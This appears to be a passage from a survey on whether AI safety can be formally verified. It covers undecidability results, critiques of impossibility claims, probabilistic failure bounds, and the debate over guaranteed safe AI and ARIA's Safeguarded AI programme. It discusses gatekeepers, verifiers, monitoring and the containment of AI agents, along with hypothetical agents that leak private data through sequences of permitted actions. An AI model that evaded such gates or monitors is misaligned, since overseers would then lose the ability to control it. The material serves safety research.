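Better models and tools can narrow the gap between a proof and the running system, but some limits would remain. Computability theory shows that no general procedure can decide whether any given program is safe. Properties such as truthfulness depend on what an action means, which a gate usually can't determine. Researchers disagree about whether proofs can give useful guarantees for powerful AI in the physical world.

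### No procedure sorts all programs

An ideal verifier would correctly classify any program as safe or unsafe. Kang and Kim prove that no such verifier exists, because it would also solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved an equivalent result in 1936. If a procedure could solve the halting problem for every program, someone could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of the prediction, making the prediction wrong.

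Here is the argument for safety, with a forbidden payment of $105,000 as the violation:

1. Suppose a procedure D correctly sorts all programs into safe and unsafe.
2. Take any program M. Write a new program that simulates M without letting it affect anything outside, and makes the forbidden payment if the simulation ends.
3. If M stops, the new program makes the payment, so it is unsafe. If M never stops, the new program never reaches the payment, so it is safe.
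4. D's answer for the new program therefore reveals whether M stops. No procedure can do that for every M, so D can't exist.

The argument requires that some program can violate the rule, and that running a simulation first neither causes nor prevents the violation. A rule that covers only a program's first thousand steps fails the second condition. Software can check such a rule by trying every input the program could read in those steps.

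Strictly, the theorem concerns machines with unlimited memory, but Kang and Kim treat real computers the same way because they have more states than anyone can check.

### Why a better AI doesn't remove the limit

Training an AI on every known attack may not enable it to recognise unsafe programs that a fixed procedure can't. Kang and Kim consider a loop in which an AI proposes possible attacks on a program and a checker runs each one. The loop returns "unsafe" if an attack works and "no violation found" if it reaches its limit on attempts. An "unsafe" result is always correct because the attack demonstrates the violation.

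The Proposer Independence result shows that the loop misses infinitely many unsafe programs. If it missed only finitely many, someone could put those programs in a table and have the loop check it before answering. The improved loop would then sort all programs correctly, which is impossible.

The proof assumes only that computer programs generate the proposals and set the budget, and that both always produce a result. It therefore applies both to an AI that lists candidates in numerical order and to the best model anyone could train. Without the budget, the loop would find every violation if the AI eventually tried every candidate, but it would run forever on a safe program.

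A better AI still finds more violations within a given budget. The result also gives no estimate of how often the loop is wrong on programs that people use, since all the programs it misses could be longer than anyone will write. The result is a reason not to treat a failed attack as proof of safety, but it doesn't make searching for attacks less worthwhile.

### Particular systems can still have proofs

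If a property is undecidable, no single procedure can decide it for every program, but a proof about a particular program may still be possible. The proof for the budget gate, for example, takes only a few lines.

In any given proof system, though, some safe programs can't be proved safe. Consider a program that searches every proof in a theory T and makes a forbidden payment if it finds a contradiction. If T is consistent, the program never pays, so it is safe. But T can't prove that it is safe, because T would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

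A payment gate does not need to work like this. Kang and Kim recommend designing a system that contains an AI agent so that its safety is proved before deployment, instead of building it first and looking for a proof afterwards. For a gate, this could mean using a fixed number of comparisons and no loops that might run forever.

A gate that reviews AI-written programs can reject any program submitted without a proof that it follows a formal rule. If the proof checker is sound, the gate never accepts a program that violates the rule. Because of undecidability, the gate also rejects some safe programs, which makes it less useful but no less safe.

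### The argument from Kolmogorov complexity

In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) argues more broadly that no fixed verifier can certify every individual decision that complies with the policy, because some of these decisions contain too much information.

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record can reproduce it. Hasan encodes each decision as a string x that contains the input, the output and the policy, and writes P(x) if the output complies. The theorem concerns any sound theory T whose proofs a program can list. For every sufficiently large n, T proves no statement of the form

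P(x) and K(x) > n.

Suppose T proved such a statement for a very large n. A program could then list T's proofs, stop at the first one that proves a statement of this form for that n, and print the x in that statement. The program needs only a fixed amount of code plus the digits of n, so it is much shorter than n. But T is sound, so K(x) is greater than n, which contradicts the fact that such a short program prints x.

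The theorem is correct and closely related to a 1974 result by Gregory Chaitin, but it doesn't imply Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant decisions above a given complexity. A gate has to establish only P(x), whereas the obstacle in the proof is the other half of the statement, K(x) > n. The proof uses nothing about P, so it would work equally well if P were "x is a string".

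Suppose a purchase request includes a memo of a million random characters. The request almost certainly has high complexity, but T may be unable to prove it. The gate can still prove compliance just by adding the price to the old total and comparing the result with $100,000, whatever the memo contains.

More generally, Kang and Kim point out that if a program can always determine whether a relation holds, then any theory with basic arithmetic can prove every true instance of it. So if software can always determine whether a decision complies with a policy, every compliant decision has a proof, however complex the decision. But under a policy such as "approve only code that never crashes", some compliant decisions may have no proof because the property is undecidable. Undecidability can affect even very short programs, like the one that searches for contradictions.

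Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each decision. The design is sensible, but it wouldn't avoid the claimed limit. A fixed checker would still have to accept the proof, so P(x) would have to be provable in the checker's theory.

### McCann's argument for an opaque component

McCann makes a different impossibility claim, about the component of Mashin that calls a language model. According to the Necessity Theorem, no computable function can replace this opaque component for every task that requires judgment. The theorem's proof is not machine-checked, unlike the proofs of most of the paper's main results.

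McCann's proof relies on Rice's theorem, which concerns properties of what programs compute, not of how they are written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has the property. McCann applies this to the property "answers every factual question correctly" and concludes that no computable function has it.

A correct function can exist even if no procedure can recognise every correct function. The program "return x + x" doubles every number, though no procedure can recognise all the programs that do so. Rice's theorem applies only if at least one program has the property in question. If no program answered every factual question correctly, a procedure could classify every program correctly by always answering "no". McCann's conclusion therefore contradicts a condition of the theorem used to prove it.

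McCann also argues that a function that answered every question correctly could identify other such functions by judging their answers to test questions. But a finite number of correct answers doesn't show that the next one will be correct.

Part of the conclusion has a simpler proof. If the factual questions include "does this program ever stop?", no computable function can answer them all. A language model, which McCann acknowledges is computable, can't either, so this gives no reason to prefer an opaque component to a readable one. A system may still need a language model in practice because nobody knows how to write explicit rules for tasks such as summarising a patient's letter, but this reflects the current state of engineering rather than a theorem.

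McCann's distinction between structural and semantic checks doesn't depend on the Necessity Theorem. Software can determine whether every directive passed through the required checks, but whether a directive's content is correct or appropriate depends on the world outside the system.

### Truth, manipulation and harm

Suppose a clinic's agent can send text messages to patients. The gate can easily check that the recipient is a patient and that the message isn't too long. "Your test was negative" and "Your test was positive" both pass, although one of them is false. A stricter gate could compare the message with the test record, much as Ren's system checks claims against tables. But the record may be wrong, and most sentences don't correspond to a field in a database.

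Kang and Kim give a general reason for the difficulty, which is that calculation alone cannot establish whether a factual claim about the world is true. It can show only that the claim follows from the recorded data. Calculation is enough to check whether a proof is valid or whether a program returned a certain output, because mathematical definitions determine the answers.

Manipulation is even harder to formalise, because it depends on the reader. The message "Only two appointments are left this week" may help one patient plan and pressure another into unnecessary treatment, and it may be true in both cases. A definition would probably have to refer to what the patient believes and what they would have chosen without the message, and a message log contains neither.

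A series of permitted actions can also do harm. Suppose the agent may publish how many of the clinic's patients have hepatitis but may not reveal anyone's diagnosis. It publishes a count of 12 on Monday and 13 on Tuesday. If Ann was the only patient to register in between and nothing else changed, anyone who knows this can work out that Ann has hepatitis.

A gate that stores Monday's count could block Tuesday's, but only if someone has written a rule for such cases. If another organisation published Monday's count, the gate might have no record of it. A gate can prevent harmful combinations only if its rules describe them and it can observe all the relevant parts.

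People can often replace a property that depends on meaning with a narrower one that software can check. For example, a clinic could require a nurse to approve the exact text of every test result message before it is sent. A proof can then show that every message sent had approval, while the nurse remains responsible for whether it is true and appropriate.

### Bounds on how often a model fails

If nobody can prove that a model's output is always acceptable, a limit on how often it is unacceptable may still be useful. Let M be the model, D the distribution of requests and H the set of harmful outputs. A probabilistic bound has the form

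P(M(x) is in H) ≤ ε, for x drawn from D.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks* showed that software can calculate such bounds for small networks such as ACAS Xu. Language models are far larger, and nobody has a formula for H that covers deception or manipulation. Researchers therefore have to draw sample requests and judge the replies.

If 3,000 independent requests produce no harmful replies, the rate of harmful replies is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. If the judge misses a fifth of harmful replies, the limit rises to 0.125%. At a million requests a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 harmful replies daily. As with McCann's random tests, the limit doesn't cover an attacker who chooses requests deliberately.

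A different method can bound the probability that a whole run ever reaches a harmful state. It uses a supermartingale certificate, which is a function V that assigns a non-negative number to each state and meets two conditions:

- In every harmful state, V is at least 1.
- From any other state, the expected value of V after the next step is no greater than its current value.

The probability of ever reaching a harmful state is then at most the initial value of V. A higher probability would require the expected value of V to rise at some point, which the second condition rules out.

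For example, suppose a robot is n metres from the edge of a platform. Each second it moves one metre away from the edge with probability 2/3, or one metre closer with probability 1/3. Let V be 1/2ⁿ, which equals 1 at the edge. A step away halves V and a step closer doubles it, so the expected value of V after a step is (2/3)(V/2) + (1/3)(2V) = V. A robot that starts ten metres from the edge therefore has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of ever falling off, however long it runs. The result depends on the two probabilities, which might be different on a wet floor.

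*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's 2026 plan for a research programme of the same name, includes certificates like this, some of them represented by neural networks. An AI would do the hard work of finding the certificate, and a small, trusted program would check it. The plan also proposes specifications that limit the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. If a power grid had a 2% chance of a blackout this winter without AI control, a specification might allow AI control to add at most 0.1 percentage points. Both probabilities would come from a model of the grid, so the bound would be only as reliable as that model.

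### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed extending such guarantees to advanced AI. As *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) summarises the proposal, an AI's outputs would pass through a system with three parts before they could affect the world:

- a world model, which describes what the outputs could lead to
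- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable results
- a verifier, which checks that the outputs meet the specification within certain bounds

The main argument for this approach is that tests can't cover every input and every future environment. Regulators already demand rigorous evidence for aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices. Ammann argues that developers of sufficiently capable or risky AI should have to meet a similar standard. Ammann considers the approach worth serious investment but doesn't present it as a solution to every AI risk.

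Andrew Dickson, one of the critics Ammann answers, objects that no engineered system in the physical world has a guarantee of this kind. Engineers formally verified software for landing the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the verification ruled out only certain internal faults, not a failed landing. Dickson argues that nobody can build an accurate enough model for many of the most serious threats. For instance, predicting whether a new DNA sequence would harm people could require simulating human bodies in detail.

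Martinez Suñe, a defender of the proposal who now works on the Safeguarded AI programme, points out in reply that a specification can limit the probability of harm and doesn't have to require a failure rate of zero.

Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the original proposal, answers the DNA example in a comment on Ammann's reply. A biosafety board could list the permitted sequences and a gate could block all others, so a DNA synthesis machine wouldn't have to predict which sequences are harmful. The gate would only compare strings, which is easy to verify. The safety of the sequences would still depend on the board's judgment, and the machine would have to resist physical tampering.

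Ammann replies that a world model doesn't have to be exact. It can be a sound overapproximation, one that allows for everything that could really happen and perhaps more. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is accurate whether the real temperature is 20 or 45. The braking car proof works this way, because it covers every disturbance within fixed limits.

It is difficult to build a model that is broad enough to be accurate and narrow enough to be useful in a proof, though it can be done for a car's brakes. For a persuasive message, a model that allowed every reaction a reader might have would rule out almost nothing. Human psychology seems the hardest case for the proposal, and one commenter asked how anyone could construct a sound overapproximation of it.

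Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, objects that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains when they discuss whether guarantees are feasible, but current and near-future AI when they argue that guarantees are necessary. Hatfield-Dodds calls the proposal "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration. Hatfield-Dodds also argues that monitoring a system at runtime would be pointless if it really had a guarantee. That objection works only against an unconditional guarantee. A proof about a car holds only while the road fits the model, so monitoring is useful for detecting when the road no longer fits.

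Dickson is right that no proof guarantees physical safety without assumptions, but a conditional guarantee can still be valuable, as the defenders argue and as it is for the car. Whether useful conditions exist for more general AI systems is an empirical question, so the lack of demonstrations matters.

### What the Safeguarded AI programme has produced

The largest test so far is the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which runs from mid-2024 to late 2027. Dalrymple led it first, and Ammann leads it now. The programme originally aimed to show advanced AI working under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical industries, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". As of April 2025, nine UK teams were to develop methods for giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees, according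 to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

ARIA has since stopped selecting a team to train specialised AI for the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for the training work to mathematical tools, cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems, and shifted its focus to cybersecurity. Ammann adds in the programme plan that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

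Cybersecurity is a more promising area for proofs because its systems are mostly software. An earlier US programme, HACMS, used verified components such as seL4 in real machines, including a manned helicopter. They withstood sustained attacks by testers.

ARIA's *Funded projects* lists theory projects, some closed and some still active, that are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and proofs. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, a team working on pharmaceutical supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models and identified possible applications. Eight new projects, which share £22 million, will test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware. Their subjects include the containment of AI agents and code on Android devices.

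The page doesn't name any deployed system with a quantitative safety guarantee, so Hatfield-Dodds's request for a demonstration still stands. If the cybersecurity projects succeed, they could make gates and sandboxes much more reliable. But that wouldn't resolve the objection from Dickson, who accepts that engineers can verify software and doubts only that such proofs can extend to its effects in the physical world.
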